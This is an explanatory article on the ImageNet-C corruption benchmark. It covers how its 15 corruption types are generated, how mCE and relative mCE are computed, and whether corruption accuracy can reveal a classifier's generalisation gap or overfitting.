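# ImageNet-C and the Generalisation Gap: Does Accuracy on Corrupted Images Reveal Overfitting?

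## What is being measured, and what is a generalisation gap?

ImageNet-C is a set of deliberately degraded photographs for testing how well computer vision systems cope with noise, blur, bad weather and digital artefacts. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They used algorithms to apply 15 types of damage, called corruptions, to ordinary photographs at five strengths, called severities, which gives 75 damaged versions of every picture. The correct label never changes, so a picture of a dog is still labelled as a dog after artificial snow is added. The damage doesn't depend on the system being tested, unlike in an adversarial attack, where someone searches for the small change that will do most harm to one particular system. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a test suite for models that handle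 images and text together, still describes ImageNet-C as the most notable benchmark for common corruptions.

ImageNet-C was designed to measure robustness, but researchers have since also tried using it to detect overfitting. A network has overfitted when it fits its training images much better than new images from the same source. The researchers hope that poor accuracy on corrupted images can identify such networks.

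### Classifiers and their datasets

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which compute their outputs through many steps of arithmetic using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training repeatedly runs labelled pictures through the network and adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to the labels. Accuracy is the share of pictures that the trained network labels correctly. Error is the share it gets wrong, so 76% accuracy means 24% error.

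High accuracy on the training pictures is little evidence that a network will do well on new ones. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* that networks can fit pictures with randomly assigned labels almost perfectly, and random labels contain nothing that could carry over to a new picture. Researchers therefore divide their labelled pictures into three sets. They fit the weights on the training set and use the validation set to choose between designs and settings, such as the size of the network or the speed at which training adjusts the weights. They should use the test set only at the end, to estimate accuracy on pictures that influenced none of these decisions. Any picture outside the training set is "held out".

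ImageNet, the source of the photographs in ImageNet-C, does not quite follow this scheme. Its standard version comes from an annual competition, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. It has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers sent queries in several languages to image search engines, then paid online workers to vote on whether each result showed the intended object. When they checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels. The organisers do not release the test labels, and *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) gives this as the reason researchers commonly use the validation images both to tune their networks and to report their final results. The validation set therefore serves as ImageNet's test set in practice, and ImageNet-C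 consists of corrupted copies of it.

CIFAR-10 is far smaller. Alex Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. He, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton took them from a larger collection of tiny web images. Training a network on such small images takes little compute, which matters because a study of overfitting needs many networks that overfit to different degrees. Hendrycks and Dietterich also released a corrupted version, CIFAR-10-C, and much of the evidence about overfitting comes from it.

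*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that popular networks rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but that accuracies do not replicate from one dataset to another, even between similar ones. A gap is a difference between two accuracies, so there is no reason to expect its size to transfer.

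### Three gaps and how they add up

Every network in this discussion has three accuracies. Training accuracy is its score on the training images. Clean accuracy is its score on uncorrupted held-out images. Corruption accuracy is its score on corrupted held-out images, averaged over all corruption types and severities. Subtracting one from another gives three gaps:

- generalisation gap = training accuracy − clean accuracy
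- corruption drop = clean accuracy − corruption accuracy
- train-to-corrupted gap = training accuracy − corruption accuracy

If one adds the generalisation gap to the corruption drop, clean accuracy cancels and the train-to-corrupted gap remains:

(training − clean) + (clean − corruption) = training − corruption

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) use the same three quantities on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, calling them GenGap, OODTestGap and OODGenGap.

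The generalisation gap measures how a network's accuracy changes between its training images and held-out images from the same source, while the corruption drop measures how accuracy changes when those held-out images are corrupted. Corruption is thus an artificial case of distribution shift, a difference between the source of the training data and the source of the test data. A shift can also be natural, as when a network trained on daytime photographs is tested on photographs taken at night.

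Two invented networks show what follows from the definitions.

| | Training accuracy | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy | Generalisation gap | Corruption drop | Train-to-corrupted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 100% | 76% | 40% | 24 points | 36 points | 60 points |
| Network B | 80% | 76% | 40% | 4 points | 36 points | 40 points |

A and B have the same accuracy on held-out images, both clean and corrupted, but A has overfitted badly and B hardly at all. They differ only in training accuracy. The generalisation gap depends on training accuracy by definition, so corruption accuracy cannot determine it, even when combined with clean accuracy. The benchmark's official score, mean corruption error, does not include training accuracy either.

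Real networks also differ in this way, though less starkly. *Generalization in neural networks* (Rohlfs, 2022) tests twelve published ImageNet classifiers on both the training and the validation images. Two of them, MobileNet v3 large and VGG-19 with batch normalisation, have almost the same clean accuracy, 74.1% and 74.2%. Their training accuracies are 92.9% and 84.7%, so their generalisation gaps are 18.8 and 10.5 points. Across all twelve networks, the gap ranges from 7.3 to 18.8 points. The widely used ResNet-101 has a gap of 12.6 points, with 90.0% training accuracy and 77.4% clean accuracy. The paper's overfitting column has larger numbers, from 19.6 to 32.6 points, because it subtracts accuracy on a newer and harder test set, which adds the effect of distribution shift to the gap.

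Because these formulas share terms, correlations between the quantities they define can mislead. Jiang and colleagues show three CIFAR-10 networks with training accuracy close to 100% and test accuracies of 55.2%, 70.6% and 85.1%. The worst was trained on data in which a fifth of the labels were corrupted. Their generalisation gaps are therefore about 45, 29 and 15 points, which is their clean error. In a pool of networks like these, anything that tracks clean accuracy will also predict the generalisation gap, so a good prediction from corruption accuracy would not show that the corruptions add information. A correlation between the generalisation gap and the train-to-corrupted gap is also suspect, because training accuracy appears in both.

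Small gaps also don't guarantee high accuracy. A program that guesses at random among 1,000 classes scores about 0.1% on every set of images, so all three of its gaps are close to zero. Nakai and colleagues warn that choosing the network with the smallest train-to-corrupted gap can favour one with lower accuracy on both clean and corrupted images.

Whether corruption accuracy and the generalisation gap move together in practice is an empirical question. They might, because an overfitted network may depend on incidental details of its training pictures, and noise or blur destroys fine detail. But a network that generalises well to sharp pictures can still fail on blurred ones simply because it has never met any. Pavlitskaya, Oswald and Zöllner (2022), in *Measuring Overfitting in Convolutional Neural Networks using Adversarial Perturbations and Label Noise*, tested corruptions on CIFAR-10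 networks with known gaps and found that the results did not separate the networks by gap clearly enough to rely on.

### Overfitting to the training set and to the test set

In this literature, "overfitting" can also mean test-set overfitting, which comes from researchers' choices and which the generalisation gap does not measure. Suppose a team trains a hundred variants of a network, each with a true accuracy of 76%, and scores them all on the same 10,000 test images. Some will score slightly higher by luck. If the team keeps the top scorer, it may report close to 77%, but the extra point will disappear on new images. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes the same process in machine learning competitions, where a team changes its model in response to held-out scores. The model then depends on the held-out data, and its public score can keep improving while its true performance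 does not.

A network can have either fault without the other. Network A would have its 24-point gap even if nobody had looked at the test set before. But the two interact, because test-set overfitting inflates clean accuracy and so makes the generalisation gap look smaller than it is.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested how much a decade of heavy use had inflated accuracy on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They built new test sets for both by repeating the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the pattern across networks suggests that test-set overfitting was not the main cause. Later networks have had more tuning on the old test images, so overfitting should have shrunk their lead over earlier ones on the new images, but the lead grew. Each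 point of accuracy gained on the old set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set, and the ranking barely changed. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder, so the drop was mainly an effect of distribution shift.

Rohlfs, by contrast, attributes the same kind of drop partly to fitting architectures and settings to the validation images. The preserved ranking and the growing lead fit Recht and colleagues' explanation better. Evidence from outside these two datasets also favours it. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little sign of serious test-set overfitting.

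Recht and colleagues use "generalization gap" to mean the random error that comes from testing on a finite sample of images. This differs from training accuracy minus clean accuracy, and is much smaller in their data.

### Why a link would be useful

Anyone who has the training images, the held-out images and the network can compute the generalisation gap by subtraction, but people often lack one of the three. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, describe the usual situation in industry, where one group trains a model and another has to use it, possibly without access to the training or test data. Many of the original ImageNet studies did not report training accuracy, so Rohlfs had to compute it.

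The problem has grown as downloading ready-made models has become common. Hugging Face is the main public site for sharing them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models disclosing available training data made up 79.3% of the site's downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025. Disclosure is rarer still when counted by model instead of by download. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) audited 1.9 million models on the site and found that only 7.1% named their training datasets in the metadata. These figures cover models of every kind, so the shares for image classifiers may differ.

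The generalisation gap is useful even when clean accuracy is known, because it helps diagnose a network's problems. Two networks with 76% clean accuracy need different remedies if one scores 100% on its training images and the other scores 80%. The gap also matters for privacy, since overfitted networks may leak sensitive training data, as Pavlitskaya and colleagues note. They point out, however, that subtracting held-out accuracy from training accuracy has limits. The held-out images may not represent the source well, and the result does not allow a fair comparison between networks trained on different datasets.

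The held-out set may also be too small. Recht and colleagues calculate that with 10,000 test images, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy is about one percentage point either way. With 100 images the margin is closer to ten points, which is more than enough to hide Network B's entire gap.

Corrupting images does less to fix a poor test set than to make up for missing training data. It still requires labelled, held-out images to start with, and corrupting 100 photographs in 75 ways produces 7,500 files that show only 100 scenes. ImageNet-C also reuses the ImageNet validation set, which researchers have been using to tune their networks for years.

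## How are the corrupted images made?

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over a set of corruptions:

corruption robustness = average over corruptions c of P( f(c(x)) = y )

Here x is an image from the usual test source and y is its correct label. The corruption turns x into c(x), the classifier assigns that image the label f(c(x)), and P is the probability that the label is right. Adversarial robustness concerns the worst case instead:

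adversarial robustness = minimum over changes δ smaller than b of P( f(x + δ) = y )

Here δ is the attacker's change to the picture and b is the limit on its size. Corruptions are often far more visible than such changes, but a classifier can do fairly well on the average corruption and still fail against an attacker.

The full definition weights each corruption by approximately how often it occurs in the real world. Apart from an adjustment for difficulty in the official score, the benchmark instead counts all 15 types equally, so zoom blur matters as much as poor contrast.

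### The 15 types

The corruption types fall into four categories: noise, blur, weather and digital. The table gives the parameters for ImageNet-sized pictures from YAMLE, a machine learning toolkit with an adapted copy of the public ImageNet-C code. *Spiking Neural Networks for Frame-based and Event-based Single Object Localization* (2022), which reuses the original code, lists the same values for Gaussian noise, impulse noise, defocus blur, frost and JPEG compression. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) lists the same values for shot noise and pixelation. Colour values run from 0 to 1 unless the table gives another unit.

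| Category | Type | What it imitates | How the code makes it | Main parameter at severities 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | Low light | Adds a random number to every colour value | Standard deviation: 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38 |
| Noise | Shot noise | Light arriving as separate particles | Replaces every colour value with a random particle count | Particles expected at full brightness: 60, 25, 12, 5, 3 |
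| Noise | Impulse noise | Bit errors | Sets some colour values to the minimum or maximum | Share of values: 3%, 6%, 9%, 17%, 27% |
| Blur | Defocus blur | A lens out of focus | Averages each pixel with its neighbours in a disc | Radius in pixels: 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| Blur | Glass blur | Frosted glass | Blurs, swaps nearby pixels at random, blurs again | Swap distance in pixels: 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 |
| Blur | Motion blur | A fast-moving camera | Smears the image along a line at a random angle | Spread of the smear: 3, 5, 8, 12, 15 |
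| Blur | Zoom blur | A camera rushing towards an object | Averages the image with enlarged copies of itself | Largest enlargement: about 10%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 30% |
| Weather | Snow | Falling snow | Whitens the image and adds streaks of white flecks | Weight of the unwhitened image: 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.65, 0.55 |
| Weather | Frost | Ice on a lens or window | Adds part of a picture of ice crystals | Weight of the ice: 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.75 |
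| Weather | Fog | Fog | Adds a random cloud pattern and rescales | Density: 1.5, 2, 2.5, 2.5, 3 |
| Weather | Brightness | Changing daylight | Raises the brightness of every pixel | Amount added: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 |
| Digital | Contrast | Lighting that changes contrast | Moves every colour value towards the image's average | Contrast kept: 40%, 30%, 20%, 10%, 5% |
| Digital | Elastic | Stretched or squeezed regions | Skews the image and shifts pixels by random amounts | Largest skew, as a share of image size: 10%, 20%, 2%, 2%, 2% |
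| Digital | Pixelate | An enlarged low-resolution image | Shrinks the image, then enlarges it again | Width after shrinking: 60%, 50%, 40%, 30%, 25% |
| Digital | JPEG | Compression artefacts | Saves the image at low quality | Quality setting: 25, 18, 15, 10, 7 |

Many of the corruption types are partly randomised, because real corruptions vary even at a fixed strength. For example, each foggy image has its own cloud pattern, and the direction of motion blur differs between images.

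Some corruption types cover less than their names suggest. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that contrast can be high or low and that brightness varies with daylight, but the code only lowers contrast and only adds brightness, and no type darkens a picture as nightfall does. Elastic distortion changes in kind as severity rises. At severities 1 and 2 it mostly bends and skews the whole picture, but from severity 3 onwards the skew almost disappears and small local ripples replace it.

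### Gaussian noise and fog step by step

Gaussian noise is the simplest of the algorithms. A digital picture stores three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. The code does the following:

1. Divide every number by 255, so that the values run from 0 to 1.
2. For each value, draw a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and the standard deviation for the chosen severity, and add it.
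3. Set any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1.
4. Multiply by 255 again.

A random draw one standard deviation above zero changes a mid-grey value of 128 to about 148 at severity 1, which is hardly visible in one pixel. At severity 5, the same draw changes it to 225, which is close to white. The code makes a separate draw for each colour, so the result is coloured speckle.

Fog needs a cloud pattern first. The code builds one with the diamond-square algorithm, a standard method for drawing random landscapes:

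1. Start with a square grid on which only the corners have values. Set the centre to the average of the corners plus a random offset.
2. Set the points midway along the sides in the same way, from the values around them. This divides the grid into smaller squares.
3. Repeat on the smaller squares with smaller random offsets, until every pixel has a value. A "decay" parameter determines how fast the offsets shrink.
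4. Rescale the pattern to run from 0 to 1.
5. Multiply the pattern by the fog density d and add it to the picture, with the same amount for red, green and blue.
6. Multiply everything by m / (m + d), where m is the largest colour value in the original picture. This brings the result back into the normal range.

The last step causes much of the loss of contrast. Suppose the brightest value in the picture is 1, and the cloud pattern has the value 0.5 at both a dark pixel of 0.2 and a light pixel of 0.8. At severity 1, the dark pixel becomes (0.2 + 0.75) / 2.5 = 0.38 and the light one becomes (0.8 + 0.75) / 2.5 = 0.62, so the difference between them shrinks from 0.6 to 0.24. At severity 5, the difference shrinks to 0.15.

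| Severity | Gaussian noise: standard deviation | The same on the 0–255 scale | Fog: density | Fog: decay | Fog: contrast left if m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 20 | 1.5 | 2 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 31 | 2 | 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 46 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 29% |
| 4 | 0.26 | 66 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 29% |
| 5 | 0.38 | 97 | 3 | 1.4 | 25% |

Fog is equally dense at severities 3 and 4. Only the decay differs: it is lower at severity 4, which leaves larger offsets at small scales and makes the fog patchier.

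### Severity is not a common scale

Each corruption type has its own five severity settings, and the same severity number does not mean the same difficulty across types. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) gives accuracies at each severity for four of the types. One of its classifiers, DCBM, bases its decisions on a list of visual concepts that people can inspect. DCBM labels 70% of clean ImageNet validation images correctly, and its accuracy on the corrupted ones is as follows.

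| Type | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 54% | 45% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Motion blur | 57% | 48% | 34% | 20% | 14% |
| JPEG | 58% | 53% | 49% | 37% | 24% |
| Fog | 56% | 52% | 46% | 40% | 28% |

The four types of corruption are almost equally hard at severity 1 but differ more at higher severities. JPEG compression at severity 3 lowers accuracy about as much as motion blur at severity 2. Some studies test only severity 3 to save computing time, so they test harsh noise alongside fairly mild compression.

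Matching the types by how much they change the pixels would not solve this. Zhang and colleagues also measured the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when a corrupted picture is closer to the original. At severity 3, the ratio is 12.7 decibels for fog, 18.4 for Gaussian noise and 27.4 for JPEG compression. So fog changes the pixel values far more than noise does, but lowers this classifier's accuracy much less.

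The order of difficulty may differ for other networks. Zhang and colleagues found the same order for three classifiers on ImageNet, but all three process images with the same network, CLIP.

### Versions for smaller images

Hendrycks and Dietterich also released CIFAR-10-C (with images 32 pixels wide), Tiny ImageNet-C, a 64-by-64-pixel version of ImageNet-C, and a version sized for Inception networks. A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, contains sequences of slightly changing frames and measures how often a network's prediction changes from one frame to the next.

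The smaller versions have their own parameters. In YAMLE's copy of the code, Gaussian noise for 32-pixel images has standard deviations of 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09 and 0.10, so the strongest noise in CIFAR-10-C is weaker than severity 2 in ImageNet-C. Fog at severity 5 has a density of 1.5, the same as severity 1 in ImageNet-C. JPEG quality never falls below 40, whereas in ImageNet-C it is already 25 at severity 1.

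CIFAR-10-C isn't easy despite its weaker settings, because small images have less detail to lose. In Zhang and colleagues' results, noise of 0.10 cuts DCBM's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95% to 40%, while noise of 0.12 cuts its accuracy on ImageNet from 70% to 45%. The comparison is loose because the two tasks differ in much more than image size, but it shows that neither severity numbers nor raw parameters can be compared directly between the two datasets.

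Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) put the point more strongly in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, an early draft that the 2019 paper replaced. They reported that results on corrupted 32-by-32 images do not predict corruption robustness on larger images. Any finding on CIFAR-10 about whether corruption accuracy is linked to the generalisation gap would therefore need a separate test on ImageNet.

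### What JPEG storage does to the images

ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption at five severities to 50,000 validation images, which makes 3.75 million pictures. To save space, they are stored as lightly compressed JPEGs. The ImageNet-C paper points out that an image with Gaussian noise therefore also has slight JPEG damage, and the same is true of the other types. The corruption drop on ImageNet-C thus includes some effect of storage, whichever type or severity is chosen.

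Compression can also undo part of a corruption. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 should give a signal-to-noise ratio of about 21.9 decibels (−20 × log₁₀ 0.08). Zhang and colleagues measured 24.5 on the published ImageNet-C files, so the stored pictures contain less noise than the code should have added. The data page *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019) shows that CIFAR-10-C was distributed as plain number arrays rather than JPEG files. Its mildest noise should give 28.0 decibels, and Zhang and colleagues measured 28.1. JPEG compression probably explains why only ImageNet-C has less noise than expected, because it discards fine colour detail and some of the noise with it.

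*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) treats corruptions applied in memory and the stored ImageNet-C files as separate tests, because JPEG compression can change accuracy significantly.

Researchers who regenerate the images introduce further differences. YAMLE's copy has a rewritten motion blur. TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, has its own version of the dataset, which fixes the randomness so that everyone who generates it gets the same images. Its release notes list corrections to the order of cropping and resizing and to the file encoding. Two papers that report results on "ImageNet-C" may therefore have tested slightly different images, so small differences between their scores may not be meaningful.

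### The extra types and the rule against training on the test

A network trained on the test corruptions will do well on them whether or not it is robust to corruptions in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich want to measure robustness to corruptions that are new to the network, so they ask researchers not to train on ImageNet-C images. They also discourage training on other images with the same 15 corruption types, and expect anyone who does this to state it clearly. They allow ordinary data augmentation, such as cropping and mirroring, and distortions outside the benchmark, such as uniform noise. The stricter 2018 draft ruled out training on any of the 75 corruptions.

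The rule against training on the test corruptions depends on researchers' honesty, and they must judge how closely a permitted distortion may resemble a test corruption. The rule also matters for studying overfitting, because training on noise can raise corruption accuracy whether or not the generalisation gap changes. A comparison between networks is therefore fair only if they were trained on similar distortions.

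Researchers still need some corrupted images on which to tune their methods. For this purpose the authors supply four extra types, one per category, which PyPI's *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, a package for corrupting one's own pictures, labels "validation functions":

- Speckle noise (noise) adds random numbers that tend to be larger where the image is brighter. Its standard deviation, as a share of the original value, rises from 0.15 to 0.6.
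- Gaussian blur (blur) replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, in which nearer pixels count for more.
- Spatter (weather) imitates drops on a lens. The code paints pale turquoise water at severities 1 to 3 and brown mud at 4 and 5.
- Saturate (digital) changes the strength of the colours. It drains them at severities 1 and 2 and exaggerates them from severity 3.

Speckle noise and Gaussian blur closely resemble some of the test corruptions. Tuning a method on them also indirectly tunes it for the noise and blur types in the test set, but much less for snow or contrast.

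### How much the types overlap

Whether the 15 types are really 15 different tests is something that Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, set out to measure. Their idea is that two corruptions overlap if training on one also helps with the other. They first define a robustness score, R, as a network's accuracy on a corruption divided by its clean accuracy. For corruptions c1 and c2 they then train three copies of the same network: M1 with c1 applied to half of the training images, M2 with c2 applied to half of them, and S on clean images only. The overlap is

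½ × [ (R(M1, c2) − R(S, c2)) / (R(M2, c2) − R(S, c2)) + (R(M2, c1) − R(S, c1)) / (R(M1, c1) − R(S, c1)) ]

with any negative result set to zero. Each fraction compares the benefit of training on the other corruption with the benefit of training on the tested one. Suppose that S has a robustness score of 0.5 on both corruptions, and that each trained network reaches 0.9 on its own. If M1 reaches 0.7 on c2 and M2 reaches 0.8 on c1, the fractions are 0.2 / 0.4 and 0.3 / 0.4, and the overlap is 0.625. Two identical corruptions would score 1.

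Laugros and colleagues computed the score for every pair of ImageNet-C types on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and got very similar results with two network designs, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. The three noises overlap heavily. Nine of the 15 types also overlap significantly: the noises, the blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression, all of which damage fine texture.

The benchmark therefore gives extra weight to one kind of weakness. To check this, Laugros and colleagues split the types into two groups. One held the noises, the blurs and pixelation, and the other held the remaining seven types. They then compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with four networks trained by methods known to improve ImageNet-C results. The four networks' error scores fell by 10 to 22 points on the first group but only by 5 to 10 on the second. (These scores are relative to an older network, AlexNet, which scores 100.)

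The benchmark also leaves out some ordinary faults. Laugros and colleagues tested two, masking the edges of a picture and covering a random square of it, and found that neither had any overlap with the 15 types. Three of the four robust networks did worse than the standard ResNet-50 on both.

Because the 15 corruption types overlap, their results are not independent evidence about overfitting. A network that depends heavily on fine texture will lose accuracy on most of the types at once, whether or not overfitting caused that dependence.

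### Do artificial corruptions stand in for real ones?

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared the 15 corruption types with real bad weather and darkness. They tested segmentation models, which label each pixel instead of the whole image, so their figures may not hold for ImageNet classifiers. All the models had trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. The researchers tested them on Cityscapes images with each corruption at severity 3, and on ACDC, which contains similar scenes photographed at night and in fog, rain and snow.

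Models that did well on the artificial corruptions tended to do well in real conditions. The correlation between average performance on the 15 types and performance on ACDC was 0.759, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable stand-in for comparing models. That seems fair for the average, although some of the correlation may reflect that better models do better on everything.

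Individual types were much less consistent:

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial snow had the strongest correlation, even though it doesn't look like real snow to a person. Artificial frost was a better guide to real fog than artificial fog was, possibly because real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, while the algorithm lays its cloud pattern over the picture without any information about distance. The poor result for brightness is less surprising, since the code only makes pictures lighter and the real test was of darkness.

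## How is a network scored, and what does the score leave out?

Impulse noise causes far more mistakes than extra brightness does, so a raw error rate means little without a baseline. Hendrycks and Dietterich compare every network with AlexNet, a well-known classifier from 2012. Their main score, mean corruption error (mCE), uses only errors on corrupted images. A companion score, relative mCE, also takes into account errors on clean images, but neither score uses training accuracy.

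### Corruption error and mCE

Write E(c, s) for a network's error on corruption type c at severity s. A prediction counts as an error if the network's single most likely label is wrong. For each type, one adds up the errors at the five severities and divides by AlexNet's total on the same images:

corruption error on c = [ E(c, 1) + … + E(c, 5) ] / [ the same sum for AlexNet ]

mCE = average corruption error over the 15 types

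Hendrycks and Dietterich give both scores as percentages of AlexNet's result, so AlexNet scores 100. Lower is better.

AlexNet's average error ranges from 56.5% on brightness to 92.3% on impulse noise. Because mCE divides a network's error on each corruption by AlexNet's, an extra percentage point of error on brightness raises the score 1.6 times as much as an extra point on impulse noise. Researchers don't need to run AlexNet, since *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists its errors to six decimal places. Those values may not quite suit images regenerated with different code.

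Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any reference would do, and later researchers have used several:

- *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) sets the reference error to 100%, which turns mCE into a plain average of error rates.
- *VLM-RobustBench* uses the model with the lowest clean accuracy on each of its two question sets.
- Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*, compare compressed networks with their uncompressed originals.

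Scores with different reference networks are not comparable, even when the numbers match. The best compressed network that Da Silva and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10-C, a ResNet-50, has an mCE of 76.7, the same as an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. Both scores mean about a quarter less error than the reference network, but the reference is the uncompressed ResNet-50 in the first case and AlexNet in the second.

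### Relative mCE

A network can get a good mCE simply by being accurate in general. To measure how much the corruptions themselves hurt, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract clean error, E(clean), at every severity, for both the tested network and AlexNet:

relative corruption error on c = [ (E(c, 1) − E(clean)) + … + (E(c, 5) − E(clean)) ] / [ the same sum for AlexNet ]

Relative mCE is the average of these 15 ratios. The 2019 paper prints the formula without the inner brackets, so a reader could think it subtracts clean error only once. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) prints the brackets, and the published scores make sense only with them.

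One example is ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise. ResNet-50 is a widely used network from 2015, and its error on clean images is 23.9%, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet.

1. AlexNet's average error on Gaussian noise is 88.6%.
2. ResNet-50's corruption error is 80, so its average error is 0.80 × 88.6 = 70.9%.
3. The noise therefore adds 70.9 − 23.9 = 47.0 points to ResNet-50's error.
4. It adds 88.6 − 43.5 = 45.1 points to AlexNet's.
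5. The relative corruption error is 47.0 / 45.1, or 104.

(Subtracting clean error only once would give 83, not the published 104.)

ResNet-50 makes far fewer mistakes than AlexNet on noisy images, yet its relative score is worse. Its clean error is 19.6 points lower than AlexNet's, but its error under noise is only 17.7 points lower. The relative score gets worse whenever clean error falls by more than corrupted error, even if both fall.

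### From AlexNet to ResNet-50

Hendrycks and Dietterich scored seven standard networks trained only on clean ImageNet images. The networks are old now, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8% | 104.4 | 117.9 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
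| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8% | 81.6 | 111.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell from 100 to 76.7, while relative mCE rose from 100 to 105.0. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* concludes that accuracy gains explain most of the improvement in mCE, and that robustness in itself had barely changed.

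One can also calculate a network's corruption accuracy from the published figures by multiplying each corruption error by AlexNet's error rate on that corruption type, averaging the results, and subtracting the average from 100%. AlexNet labels about 21% of the corrupted images correctly and ResNet-50 about 39%. Their corruption drops, meaning the fall in accuracy from clean to corrupted images, are 35.4 and 37.1 points.

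"Barely changed" is a fair description of those drops, but it depends on measuring robustness by subtraction. Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, a benchmark for models that work with sensor data, divide error under corruption by clean error instead, and describe their ratio as playing the same role as relative mCE. Laugros and colleagues divide corruption accuracy by clean accuracy. Applied to these two networks, the three methods disagree:

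| Measure | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy minus corruption accuracy | 35.4 points | 37.1 points | slightly worse |
| Corrupted error divided by clean error | 1.8 | 2.6 | much worse |
| Corruption accuracy divided by clean accuracy | 0.37 | 0.51 | much better |

None of the three is simply correct. AlexNet starts with less accuracy to lose, which limits its drop, while ResNet-50's clean error is so low that any increase looks large as a ratio. A program that guessed labels at random would have a perfect relative mCE of 0 and an mCE of about 129. Brandt and colleagues therefore recommend reading absolute and relative scores together.

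Relative mCE is also sensitive to the corruption types that barely raise AlexNet's error. JPEG compression adds only 17.2 points to it, so a moderate increase in another network's error produces a very high ratio. SqueezeNet's relative corruption error on JPEG is 229, and without JPEG its relative mCE would be about 110 instead of 117.9. Leaving out JPEG and elastic distortion would lower ResNet-50's score from 105.0 to almost exactly 100. The published rise in relative mCE is therefore weak evidence that robustness declined, though it is consistent with robustness having hardly improved.

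### Networks that depart from the pattern

Hendrycks and Dietterich also found networks whose mCE was much lower than expected from their clean error. The clearest cases are DenseNets and ResNeXts, which combine more of the features they compute than a ResNet does. In a DenseNet, for example, later layers receive the outputs of many earlier layers directly.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
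|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

DenseNet-121 makes more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean images but fewer on corrupted ones. VGG-19 with batch normalisation has a clean error only 0.2 points higher than DenseNet-121's, but its mCE is 8.2 points higher. ResNeXt-50's clean error is one point lower than ResNet-50's, and its mCE is 8.5 points lower. The larger DenseNet and ResNeXt models improve on the smaller ones in every column.

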